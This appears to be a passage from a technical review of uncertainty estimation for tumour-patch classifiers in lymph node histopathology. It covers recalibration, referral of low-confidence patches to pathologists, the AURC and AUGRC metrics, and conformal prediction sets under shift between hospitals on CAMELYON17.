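An evaluator can estimate $\tau$ by fitting a separate offset to each slide. If $\tau$ is near 1, one slide is almost useless for recalibration, ten give a rough correction, and 25 give a fairly good one. The formula treats slides as independent, so they should come from different patients. Two slides from one patient usually show the same tumour and may have been stained in the same run. Choosing slides stained on different days also helps.

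Most of the slides need to contain tumour, because normal tissue alone can't show where tumour scores have moved. A hospital can pick positive slides from its pathology reports, but tumour will then be more common among the labelled patches than in routine work. The evaluator corrects for this with another offset, given by Bayes' rule. If half the labelled patches contain tumour and only 1% of routine patches do, the evaluator subtracts $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, from every score.

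Checking the offset requires slides from other patients, because it will look better than it is on the slides used to fit it. This is difficult on CAMELYON17-WILDS, where Utrecht has only ten slides and two or three of them contain most of the tumour. The tumour outlines that Ling and colleagues added in CAMELYON+ make the check easier, because about 25 of Utrecht's 100 training slides contain tumour.

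A hospital can also use its labels to retrain the model. In the experiment by Koh and colleagues, adding a single Utrecht slide to the training data raised accuracy by 12 points. Retraining can improve the ranking of patches, which no offset or temperature can do, so it is the better use of labels when AUROC has fallen. When AUROC is still high, an offset takes less work, and it works even for a commercial product whose network the hospital cannot change, provided the hospital can see the product's scores.

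## Referring uncertain patches to a pathologist

Recalibration can bring a network's probabilities closer to the truth, but most of its wrong answers remain. A hospital can limit the harm by accepting the network's answer only when its confidence is high and sending the other patches to a pathologist. This method, called selective classification, needs a classifier, a confidence for each answer, and a threshold below which a patch goes to the pathologist.

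Referral works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. The confidences don't have to be calibrated. For example, if a department refers the least confident fifth of its patches, halving every confidence score doesn't change which patches it refers.

### What a referral rate of 20% achieves

Suppose a network classifies 10,000 patches and gets 1,500 of them wrong, and the hospital refers the 2,000 least confident.

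| Confidence | Errors among the 2,000 referred | Errors among the 8,000 kept | Accuracy on kept patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 300 | 1,200 | 85% |
| Useful | 900 | 600 | 92.5% |
| Perfect ranking | 1,500 | 0 | 100% |

When the network's confidence is informative, 60% of its errors are among the referred patches, and accuracy on the rest rises from 85% to 92.5%. The pathologist also reviews 1,100 patches that the network had classified correctly. If the pathologist makes no mistakes, the network and pathologist together get 94% of the 10,000 patches right. With uninformative confidence they would still get 88%, because the pathologist has replaced the network on a fifth of the patches. A study that reports only this combined accuracy can therefore make uninformative confidence look useful.

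An accuracy-reject curve plots the accuracy on kept patches against the share referred. A risk-coverage curve holds the same information in another form. Coverage is the share of patches kept, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of errors with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{number of patches with confidence} \ge \tau} .$$

In the example with useful confidence, coverage is 0.8 and selective risk is 0.075. The area under the accuracy-reject curve (AUARC, higher is better) and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, lower is better) each average over all possible thresholds. If both use ordinary accuracy, they add up to 1.

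### Scores that mix accuracy with ranking

For a classifier with error rate $e$, AURC is about $e$ if the confidences are uninformative and $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$ if they rank every error below every correct answer. At 85% accuracy, these limits are 0.150 and 0.012. A network with 95% accuracy and uninformative confidences has an AURC of about 0.050, lower than that of many networks with 85% accuracy and quite good confidences. A lower AURC can therefore come from higher accuracy, a better ranking or both.

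Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because a hospital wants to avoid unnoticed errors, whether by preventing them or by referring the patches to a pathologist. However, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that AURC gives far too much weight to the most confident errors. When the software keeps only a few patches, one error among them makes the selective risk very high. If the most confident of 10,000 answers is wrong, it adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking. AURC can even improve when both accuracy and ranking get worse.

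Their correction divides the number of kept errors by the number of all patches, including those referred. In the example, this generalised risk is 600/10,000, or 0.06. The area under its curve, AUGRC, is

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac12 (1-a)^2 ,$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the chance that a wrong answer has lower confidence than a right one. AUGRC has a simple meaning. Pick a patch at random and use the confidence of another random patch as the threshold. AUGRC is the chance that the first patch is an error and stays with the network. The most confident error now counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

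AUGRC still combines accuracy with ranking, but unlike with AURC, any improvement in either one improves the score. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, including CAMELYON17-WILDS, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On a set of everyday photos, AURC gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking because the other method made a few very confident errors, on photos that turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled. The same could happen on CAMELYON17, since some of its "normal" patches contain tumour cells that nobody outlined.

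Results from Pocevičiūtė and colleagues show that ranking alone is also a poor guide. They varied the cut-off above which their network classified a patch as tumour and measured how well its softmax confidence detected the resulting errors on the CAMELYON16 test slides. The last column is calculated from their figures using the formula.

| Cut-off | Accuracy | $\text{AUROC}_f$ | AUGRC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
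| 0.1 | 93.5% | 0.723 | 18.9 |
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 0.798 | 19.6 |
| 0.9 | 87.5% | 0.879 | 21.0 |

As the cut-off rises, the network makes more errors, and the extra ones are easy to detect. Only for this reason does error detection seem to improve greatly, while AUGRC gets slightly worse. At a cut-off of 0.9, the network labels every patch with a tumour probability between 0.5 and 0.9 as normal, and many of the resulting errors lie near 0.5, where confidence is lowest.

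An $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 0.80 also doesn't mean that referral finds 80% of the errors. The paper's abstract reports detecting "between 70% and 90% of the mispredictions", but this appears to restate $\text{AUROC}_f$ values. The share of errors found depends on how many patches the hospital refers. If 15% of answers are wrong, and confidence, on a suitable scale, follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, then referring the least confident fifth of the patches finds about 54% of the errors.

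### Referral across the five hospitals

Mehrtens and colleagues tested referral on 256×256-pixel patches from the 50 outlined slides. They counted a patch as tumour if the outline covered more than a quarter of it and as normal if it covered none, and left out the rest. They trained ResNet-34 networks with random colour changes and compared eight methods: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, test-time augmentation, stochastic variational inference, and an ensemble of each. They repeated everything with five seeds on two splits.

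| Split | Training hospitals | New hospitals | Scanners at the new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak shift | Centres 0, 2 and 4 | Centres 1 and 3 | Same type as centre 0 |
| Strong shift | Centres 0, 1 and 3 | Centres 2 and 4 | Both new |

The tests at the training hospitals used only six slides, the two from each hospital with the median amount of tumour. Because normal patches far outnumber tumour patches, Mehrtens and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The table gives the area under the balanced accuracy-reject curve in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

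| Method | Weak: training hospitals | Weak: new hospitals | Strong: training hospitals | Strong: new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 91.1 (1.9) | 93.8 (0.9) | 90.6 (1.7) | 94.0 (1.5) |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 (0.7) | 93.5 (0.4) | 91.8 (0.7) | 96.4 (0.4) |
| Dropout | 91.2 (1.3) | 94.7 (1.1) | 88.6 (3.0) | 96.1 (0.9) |
| Dropout ensemble | 91.3 (1.0) | 94.9 (0.3) | 90.5 (0.8) | 96.3 (0.7) |
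| Test-time augmentation | 92.0 (1.4) | 93.1 (1.7) | 93.2 (0.5) | 96.1 (0.2) |
| Augmentation ensemble | 90.5 (0.5) | 92.8 (0.6) | 93.3 (0.2) | 95.5 (1.0) |
| Variational | 91.6 (3.3) | 94.7 (1.5) | 89.5 (2.7) | 96.4 (1.1) |
| Variational ensemble | 91.8 (1.3) | 94.6 (0.5) | 89.6 (0.6) | 97.4 (0.2) |

Referral raised balanced accuracy for every method, and most of the gain came from the first 20% of patches. Test-time augmentation was the least dependable method. Its balanced accuracy stopped rising at the new hospitals of the weak split once half the patches had been referred, and its ensemble's balanced accuracy didn't rise steadily even at the training hospitals. A different method ranked first in each column.

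Mehrtens and colleagues recommend ensembles as the most consistent choice. Their figures support this mainly by showing that an ensemble's result depends less on the seed. The ensemble had a smaller standard deviation than its single counterpart in 15 of the 16 comparisons, but a larger area in only four of the eight comparisons at new hospitals.

They also left out each hospital in turn and ranked the methods by area at that hospital, with 1 as the best. The last column shows each method's average rank.

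| Method | Centre 0 | Centre 1 | Centre 2 (Utrecht) | Centre 3 | Centre 4 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Variational | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Augmentation ensemble | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Test-time augmentation | 4 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Variational ensemble | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4.8 |
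| Dropout ensemble | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Dropout | 6 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.8 |

The plain single network has the best average rank, but five hospitals are too few to establish that it is the best method, because a mean of five random ranks would have a standard deviation of about 1. The table also shows that testing only on Utrecht can be misleading. The variational ensemble came first there and last at centre 0, while the single network had its worst result at Utrecht.

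### Why the new hospitals looked easier

In both splits, every method had a larger area at the new hospitals than at the training hospitals. Mehrtens and colleagues attributed this to centre 3 in the weak split and centre 4 in the strong one. Slides from both centres have unusually large tumours, so they supply many patches that are entirely tumour, which the networks classify easily and with high confidence. Results for the individual hospitals fit this explanation. In the strong split, the single network's area was 95.4% at centre 4 but 89.3% at Utrecht, slightly below its 90.6% at the training hospitals.

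They also computed balanced accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on each slide and took the median across slides, so that a few large tumours would not dominate the results. Each table cell below gives median balanced accuracy, then median ECE, both in percent.

| Method | Weak: training hospitals | Weak: new hospitals | Strong: training hospitals | Strong: new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
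| Single network | 85.5 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 3.2 | 80.2 / 1.8 | 74.0 / 3.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.1 / 2.2 | 68.6 / 3.1 | 81.3 / 1.4 | 79.4 / 3.9 |
| Dropout | 85.4 / 2.2 | 68.4 / 3.2 | 79.5 / 1.4 | 73.5 / 4.7 |
| Dropout ensemble | 86.9 / 2.4 | 69.4 / 3.2 | 81.4 / 1.4 | 76.6 / 4.5 |
| Test-time augmentation | 86.9 / 1.9 | 68.7 / 3.0 | 81.1 / 1.6 | 73.2 / 5.8 |
| Augmentation ensemble | 86.7 / 1.9 | 70.5 / 2.9 | 82.2 / 1.6 | 73.5 / 5.7 |
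| Variational | 83.2 / 2.1 | 67.3 / 3.2 | 79.1 / 1.7 | 69.6 / 4.9 |
| Variational ensemble | 87.3 / 2.0 | 68.6 / 3.2 | 81.3 / 1.7 | 74.9 / 6.1 |

The new hospitals now look harder, as expected, but the single network's balanced accuracy fell by 16 points in the "weak" split and by only 6 in the "strong" one. Mehrtens and colleagues don't explain this. The most likely reason is that the two splits use different slides. Among the positive slides in the public training half of CAMELYON17, micrometastases and isolated tumour cells make up 68% at centres 1 and 3 but 38% at centres 2 and 4. If the ten outlined slides from each hospital follow the same pattern, a typical positive slide in the weak split has a small tumour, with a large share of its tumour patches on the difficult edge. The starting accuracies also come from different sets of six slides. The labels "weak" and "strong" therefore describe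 the scanners and are a poor guide to how hard the test is.

ECE rose at the new hospitals for every method, and in the strong split it more than doubled for all of them. The values aren't comparable with the higher ones from CAMELYON17-WILDS, because most patches here are normal and easy. In the strong split, the variational ensemble had the largest rejection area and the highest ECE. A department that refers a fixed share of patches might choose it, but a department that shows probabilities to pathologists should not.

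ECE also depends on the labelling rule. In a further experiment on the training hospitals of the strong split, Mehrtens and colleagues added patches that were up to a quarter tumour to the training set, labelled as tumour. The single network's ECE on the unchanged test patches rose from 1.8% to 5.3%. CAMELYON17-WILDS has a similarly inclusive rule. When Mehrtens and colleagues flipped a quarter of all training labels at random, accuracy stayed near 96% but ECE reached 27%. An ECE that far above the error rate means the network had become underconfident, as expected after training on labels that are often wrong.

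### Does anything reliably beat softmax confidence?

Jaeger and colleagues compared a wider range of confidence scores on the official CAMELYON17-WILDS split. They trained a ResNet-50 ten times for each method, without colour augmentation, and a vision transformer pretrained on everyday photos. Several scores require extra training. ConfidNet is an additional network that predicts the probability the classifier gives to the true class. DeepGamblers adds an "abstain" output, which serves as the confidence score in the table, and DeVries and Taylor's method trains a separate confidence output. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a patch's features are from those of the training patches. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000.

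| Network | Confidence score | Accuracy at Utrecht | $\text{AUROC}_f$ at Utrecht | AURC, training hospitals | AURC, Utrecht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Softmax | 73.9% | 0.712 | 10.1 | 143 |
| ResNet-50 | Dropout | 73.6% | 0.700 | 6.9 | 151 |
| ResNet-50 | ConfidNet | 73.9% | 0.736 | 5.0 | 132 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepGamblers | 69.5% | 0.656 | 4.1 | 218 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepGamblers network, softmax with dropout | 65.2% | 0.628 | 4.3 | 273 |
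| ResNet-50 | DeVries and Taylor | 66.9% | 0.631 | 33.8 | 282 |
| Transformer | Softmax | 83.4% | 0.786 | 0.1 | 63 |
| Transformer | Dropout | 60.5% | 0.644 | 0.1 | 304 |
| Transformer | Mahalanobis | 83.4% | 0.682 | 1.2 | 95 |

Softmax is close to the best score for both networks. ConfidNet did better at Utrecht, but its AURC on wildlife photos was more than twice that of softmax, so a developer could not have relied on it in advance. Results at the training hospitals were also no help in choosing a method. DeepGamblers had the lowest AURC of all the ResNet-50 methods there, but a much higher AURC than softmax at Utrecht. Both versions of the transformer were 99.6% accurate on patches from the training hospitals, but the one with dropout lost 23 more points of accuracy at Utrecht.

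The table may also contain an example of the flaw in AURC. The method of DeVries and Taylor has slightly higher accuracy and $\text{AUROC}_f$ at Utrecht than the DeepGamblers network with dropout, but a worse AURC. Averaging over ten very different runs could also produce this result.

Softmax confidence was still much less useful at Utrecht than at the training hospitals, where the ResNet-50 had 94% accuracy and an $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 0.892. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, referring a fifth of the patches would raise accuracy from 94% to about 98% at the training hospitals, but from 74% to only about 80% at Utrecht.

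Pocevičiūtė and colleagues found only a small benefit from methods more elaborate than a single network's softmax confidence. At a cut-off of 0.5, the $\text{AUROC}_f$ on their Swedish slides was 0.779 for softmax confidence, 0.788 for test-time augmentation and 0.791 for an ensemble of five networks. Monte Carlo dropout reached only 0.622. Thagaard and colleagues had found a larger gain for ensembles at a new hospital.

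Mehrtens and colleagues ranked patches either by variance, which measures how much the predictions disagree, or by the confidence of the average prediction. Ranking by variance never gave a larger area in their 21 comparisons, which covered seven methods.

Credal ensembles are a newer candidate. Wang and colleagues reused the strong split to compare an ensemble of five networks with a single network trained to reproduce the ensemble's intervals. Over five runs, the areas at the new hospitals were as follows.

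| Patches referred first | Ensemble | Single network trained on its intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total uncertainty | 96.6% (0.2) | 97.1% (0.2) |
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 95.9% (0.4) | 97.1% (0.2) |

At the training hospitals, both had areas between 97.4% and 97.7%. The result is some evidence that intervals learned from familiar images can still be useful at a new hospital. However, an area doesn't show whether the single network classified more patches correctly or ranked its errors better, and the test has no ordinary single network for comparison. Using one from Mehrtens and colleagues wouldn't be fair, because a deep ensemble on the same split has an area of 97.7% at the training hospitals in one study and 91.8% in the other. That difference is more than ten times the half-point gain over the ensemble on total uncertainty. In its own rejection test, CreDRO was also compared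 with a standard ensemble, which it beat.

No method in these studies reliably beats softmax confidence at a new hospital. A deep ensemble is the most reasonable upgrade if a department can run five passes per patch, since it reduces dependence on the seed and sometimes improves the ranking. Improving the classifier is likely to help more. At Utrecht, replacing the ResNet-50 with the transformer while still using softmax confidence more than halved AURC, a far larger gain than any of the special confidence scores achieved.

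One easy precaution is to store the confidences with enough digits. With 16-bit numbers, 82% of one transformer's confidences on CAMELYON17-WILDS rounded to exactly 1, and its $\text{AUROC}_f$ fell from 0.964 to 0.886 because those patches were tied in the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit numbers. With two classes, ranking patches by the distance of the raw score from zero also avoids the problem.

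### Setting the threshold at home

The area under a curve averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. A developer usually sets it on validation patches from the training hospitals, for example so that 20% of them fall below it. The same threshold can produce a very different referral rate at another hospital.

Suppose that half the patches at the training hospitals are tumour, and that scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 for tumour patches, a mean of −4 for normal patches, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. Referring patches with confidence below 0.91 then sends 20% of them to a pathologist. The table shows what happens with the same threshold if the scores change at a new hospital. Percentages are shares of all patches.

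| Scores at the new hospital | Referred | Wrong before referral | Wrong and not referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| All halved | 63% | 2.3% | under 0.01% |
| All doubled | 7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| All 4 lower | 38% | 25% | 6% |
| All 8 lower | 10% | 49% | 40% |

Halving the scores sends the pathologist too many patches that the network classified correctly. Lowering them is more dangerous. Lowering them by 4 nearly doubles the referral rate, which might at least alert someone. Lowering them by 8 halves the original rate because most tumour scores have moved past the uncertain region and look confidently normal, so the network misses nearly all the tumour. A low referral rate at a new hospital is therefore no evidence that the network is working well.

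The effect also depends on how common tumour is. If only 1% of patches contain tumour, nearly all patches are normal, and a shift of 4 would move their scores further from zero. The referral rate would then fall from 20% to about 1%, which a department could easily mistake for an improvement.

A developer can instead choose the threshold to limit the error rate among kept patches. Jaeger and colleagues tried this on everyday photos with an algorithm that keeps as many images as possible while holding the error rate below 15% with a chosen probability. The limit held on familiar photos but began to fail on artificially corrupted ones. The algorithm's guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the validation images, which is not true of patches from a new hospital.

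Referring a fixed share of the new hospital's patches solves the workload problem and needs no labels, but it doesn't control errors. In the example with scores 4 lower, referring the least confident 20% would leave an error rate of about 19% among the remaining patches, compared with about 0.1% at the training hospitals. The pathologist would also have to review that 20% even if the network had made no mistakes.

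Pocevičiūtė and colleagues used uncertainty without a referral step, combining one network's tumour probability with an uncertainty measure so that doubtful "normal" answers became "tumour". With ensemble entropy as the measure, accuracy stayed high over a wider range of cut-offs on both the Dutch and Swedish slides, which they took as a sign of robustness. Much of this effect may come from a change of scale. An entropy of half its maximum corresponds to a tumour probability of about 0.11, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the combined score acts much like a cut-off of 0.11 on the probability, and their network was already more accurate at a low cut-off.

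### Errors with high confidence

A referral rule based on confidence will miss high-confidence errors unless the department refers nearly every patch. For example, the small neural network that Zheng and colleagues tested at Utrecht typically gave the tumour patches it missed a tumour probability of about 1% or less. With a confidence threshold of 0.91, most of these patches would never reach a pathologist.

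Referral can lower accuracy on the patches that are kept. For example, a network might find 70 of 100 tumour patches and miss 30, 20 of them with high confidence. If referral removes 50 of the correct answers and the other 10 misses, 20 correct answers and 20 misses remain, and accuracy on tumour patches falls from 70% to 50%. Overall accuracy can hide this drop when most patches are normal, so an evaluator should plot a separate curve for each class.

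Lowering the confidence threshold for accepting "tumour" answers and raising it for "normal" answers sends more possible missed tumours to the pathologist for the same workload. This helps with tumour patches whose predicted probability of tumour has fallen to 0.1 or 0.2, but not with those at 0.001. An ensemble doesn't help with those either if all its members' predictions have shifted in the same way. To find such errors, a pathologist has to look at some of the patches on which the network is most confident.

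## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the true label at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. For a tumour patch the set can be {tumour}, {normal} or both, and a patch with both labels goes to the pathologist, much as in referral by confidence. The coverage rate is mathematically guaranteed even if the classifier is badly calibrated, but the method needs labelled patches that resemble those the classifier will be used on.

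### Split conformal prediction step by step

The usual version, split conformal prediction, keeps $n$ labelled patches out of training and uses them for calibration. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, set out the procedure:

1. Give each calibration patch a nonconformity value, which is high when its true label looks unlikely to the classifier. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability of the true label. At a tumour probability of 0.8, a tumour patch gets 0.2 and a normal patch gets 0.8.
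2. Choose the share $\alpha$ of sets that may miss the true label, for example 0.1.
3. Sort the values and take the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. If that position is beyond $n$, the threshold is infinite and every set contains both labels.
4. For a new patch, compute the nonconformity value of each possible label and put the label in the set if its value is at most $\hat q$.

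With 19 calibration patches and a target of 90%, the position is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. Suppose the 18th smallest value is 0.7. The set then includes "tumour" when the tumour probability is at least 0.3 and "normal" when it is at most 0.7. A patch with a tumour probability of 0.95 gets {tumour}, one at 0.1 gets {normal}, and one at 0.6 gets both labels.

A threshold below 0.5 leaves some sets empty. At 0.4, for instance, a label needs a probability of at least 0.6, so a patch whose two labels each have a probability of 0.5 gets no label. The threshold falls below 0.5 when the classifier's accuracy is higher than the target coverage. With this nonconformity value, no threshold can produce both empty sets and two-label sets.

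The guarantee is

$$P\big(\text{true label} \in \text{set}\big) \ge 1-\alpha ,$$

and its premise is that the calibration patches and the new patch are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. In the example, the new patch's value is then equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so it is among the lowest 18 with a probability of 90%.

This guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is an average over all patches and over all calibration sets that might have been drawn. It does not hold for tumour patches separately. If 1% of patches contain tumour, a method can reach 95% coverage even if its prediction sets omit the correct label for every tumour patch. Computing one threshold from the tumour patches and another from the normal patches gives a guarantee for each class, but requires enough labelled patches of both.

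### How a new hospital breaks the premise

The invented classifier from the referral example has scores on balanced patches that centre on 4 for tumour and −4 for normal. A 99% coverage target at the training hospitals gives both labels to patches with a tumour probability between 0.34 and 0.66. The table shows the effect of keeping the same threshold when a new stain lowers the scores.

| Scores at the new hospital | Coverage, all patches | Coverage, tumour patches | Patches with both labels |
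|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 99% | 3.7% |
| All 4 lower | 81% | 63% | 13% |
| All 8 lower | 52% | 5% | 1.9% |

After the largest shift the sets look more decisive than at home, although they miss nearly all the tumour.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the coverage guarantee on CAMELYON17. They trained five ResNet-34 networks on data from three hospitals and calibrated them on 1,000 random patches. Coverage matched the target on test patches from the same hospitals but fell short at the other two. They number the hospitals from 1 to 5, so the new ones are probably centres 1 and 3, whose slides were scanned with a type of scanner already present in training. If so, the guarantee failed even though the type of scanner was familiar. Coverage also failed when they kept the hospitals the same and changed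 only the share of tumour patches, because coverage differed between the two classes.

Outside pathology, the loss of coverage at new sites ranges from mild to extreme. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) found that prediction sets were larger at an external hospital, but coverage violations were still much worse than at the home hospital. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five kidney-disease models met a 90% coverage target on their home data. On a small demonstration cohort from elsewhere, all five covered between 21% and 25% of patients, less than the 50% expected from guessing at random.

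### Many patches from one slide

The premise is doubtful even at a familiar hospital, because patches from the same slide are correlated. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) show in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* that ordinary split conformal prediction has no general guarantee for data grouped this way. If we assume the same within-slide correlation as before, 0.05, in whether the sets contain the true label, coverage on individual slides varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

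Their correction treats slides, and not patches, as the exchangeable units. With $K$ calibration slides, each patch on slide $k$ gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{(K+1)\,N_k},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of patches on that slide. Every slide therefore counts equally. An imaginary extra slide with infinite nonconformity gets the remaining weight, $1/(K+1)$. The threshold is the value at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$, and the guarantee applies to a random patch from a new slide.

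The threshold is finite only if the real slides hold at least $1-\alpha$ of the weight. A 90% target therefore needs at least nine slides, a 95% target 19 and a 99% target 99, however many patches each slide supplies. With only nine slides and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest value on any of the slides, so a single mislabelled patch that the network classifies with near-certainty would put both labels in almost every set. With 19 slides and the same target, one slide's worth of weight can lie above the threshold.

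By the same arithmetic, a 90% guarantee for a new hospital requires at least nine calibration hospitals not used in training, and the new hospital must be exchangeable with them. CAMELYON17 has five hospitals, so training on two and calibrating on three would support a guarantee of at most 75% for a sixth.

### A target that mixes two hospitals

Zhou and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 on centre 0 alone and tested it on a mixture of patches, 90% from centre 0 and 10% from Utrecht. They drew the labelled calibration patches from the same mixture. Their method, Audited Conformal Prediction, uses half of these calibration patches to train an audit model and the other half to set the threshold. The audit model is a random forest that estimates how likely the network is to be right on a given patch.

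They tried several ways of using the audit. One replaces the network's probabilities with the audit model's. This works well with two classes, because if the network is probably wrong, the other label is probably right. Another keeps the network's probabilities and adjusts the threshold based on the audit model's estimate of the network's reliability.

The table gives results for 500 calibration patches and a 90% coverage target. The least reliable patches are those where the network correctly classified at most a third of the 50 most similar patches in a separate labelled set.

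| Method | Coverage, all | Set size, all | Coverage, least reliable | Set size, least reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.1% | 1.04 | 19.7% | 1.10 |
| With temperature scaling | 90.0% | 1.07 | 27.1% | 1.18 |
| With a retrained network | 90.1% | 1.25 | 88.8% | 1.36 |
| Audit replaces probabilities | 90.1% | 1.05 | 78.8% | 1.49 |
| Audit adjusts threshold | 90.9% | 1.09 | 83.7% | 1.82 |

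Every method reaches 90% coverage overall, but they differ in conditional coverage, the coverage within a group of patches. Ordinary split conformal prediction covers only a fifth of the least reliable patches. Judging by the averages, this group makes up only about 2% of the mixture, so its low coverage barely affects the total. The audit corrects most of this undercoverage with little increase in overall set size. Retraining covers the group slightly better than the audit does, but adds a second label to many more patches outside it.

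This test is much easier than testing on an unseen hospital. The calibration patches come from the target mixture, so the guarantee's premise holds by design and marginal coverage is assured. A method could miss every Utrecht patch and still reach 90% coverage by covering every patch from centre 0. The 500 calibration patches also include about 50 labelled ones from Utrecht. Zhou and colleagues describe random splits with no separation by slide, so the Utrecht calibration patches probably share slides with the test patches.

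Raising Utrecht's share to 40% left the marginal coverage of split conformal prediction at 90%, while its average set size rose to 1.28. Coverage of the least reliable patches was still only 49%. The experiment is good evidence that an audit helps a hospital group that keeps labelling new cases as its case mix changes, but it is not evidence about hospitals without labels.

### Vision-language models at Utrecht

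Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) ran a harder test in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*. A vision-language model learns from images paired with text and can classify a patch by comparing it with written descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. They used four such models without further training, calibrated them on other hospitals with a 95% coverage target, and tested them on 5,000 tumour and 5,000 normal patches from Utrecht. The last two columns are calculated from their split conformal results.

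| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Average set size | Patches with a single label | Single labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 62.1% | 94.5% | 1.720 | 28% | 20% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 42.6% | 89.2% | 1.799 | 20% | 54% |
| PubMedCLIP | 50.2% | 81.2% | 1.572 | 43% | 44% |
| MedSigLIP | 40.4% | 95.5% | 1.953 | 5% | 96% |

BiomedCLIP's coverage of 94.5% looks like a success. But an average set size of 1.720 means that, if no set is empty, 72% of patches received both labels. Those sets are always correct and never useful. All the errors, 5.5% of the patches, must therefore fall among the 28% with a single label:

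$$\frac{1-\text{coverage}}{2-\text{set size}} = \frac{0.055}{0.280} \approx 0.20 .$$

About one in five of BiomedCLIP's definite answers is wrong. The share would be lower if some sets were empty, because empty sets would account for some of the misses. However, the simple nonconformity value described above rules out empty sets whenever two-label sets occur.

MedSigLIP is the only one of the four that met the target, and nearly all its single-label answers are wrong. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker had warned of this with an invented example in which a predictor meets a 90% target by giving both labels to 90% of patches and a wrong single label to the rest. Coverage therefore can't be interpreted without the set size and the error rate among single-label answers.

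Akhtar and Tanveer also measured that error rate directly for their own method, which adapts the threshold to each patch's neighbourhood and refuses patches unlike the reference data. For BiomedCLIP, 8.0% of the remaining single labels were wrong, close to the 7.5% calculated from the formula. The match was looser for OpenAI CLIP, at 39% measured and 47% calculated. The method improved on split conformal prediction, but it gave a definite answer for only 21% of patches.

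These models are weak tumour classifiers, and three of them are no better than guessing, so the figures do not indicate how well a network trained on lymph nodes would perform. They do show that a conformal method can reach its target coverage with a bad classifier by returning sets that contain both labels.

### Hospitals with and without their own labels

A hospital can restore the guarantee's premise by labeling some of its own slides and calibrating on them. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) notes that calibrating only on a group's own data gives valid predictions for that group. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker did this with 1,000 patches from the new hospitals, and coverage returned to the target. They drew those patches at random, so the same slides may have supplied both calibration and test patches. Coverage will probably match the target less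 closely when a hospital applies its calibration to future slides.

Recalibration can restore coverage without making the sets useful. In the invented example with all scores 8 lower, recalibrating a single threshold brings coverage back to 99% by giving both labels to 98% of the tumour patches. Separate thresholds for tumour and normal patches can move independently, so they undo the shift and return the share of patches with both labels to 3.7%. Calibrating them requires enough slides with tumour. CAMELYON+ has outlines for about 25 positive Utrecht slides, which would support a slide-level guarantee of 95% for tumour patches but not one of 99%.

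A department whose main concern is to limit errors among the definite answers needs a guarantee other than coverage. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker recommend a confidence threshold with a guaranteed error limit, like the one Jaeger and colleagues tried on everyday photos. On CAMELYON17, calibrating with 10,000 patches allowed higher guaranteed accuracies than calibrating with 1,000.

*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of brain-network studies, suggests weighting each calibration case by how much more common such cases are at the new site than at the old one. A hospital without labels could use this method, since the weights need only unlabelled images, but it works only if the two sites' images overlap and a given image is equally likely to show tumour at both. Where a simple classifier can tell the hospitals apart, as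 it often can from foundation-model features, almost no old patch resembles the new ones, and a few calibration patches would receive nearly all the weight.

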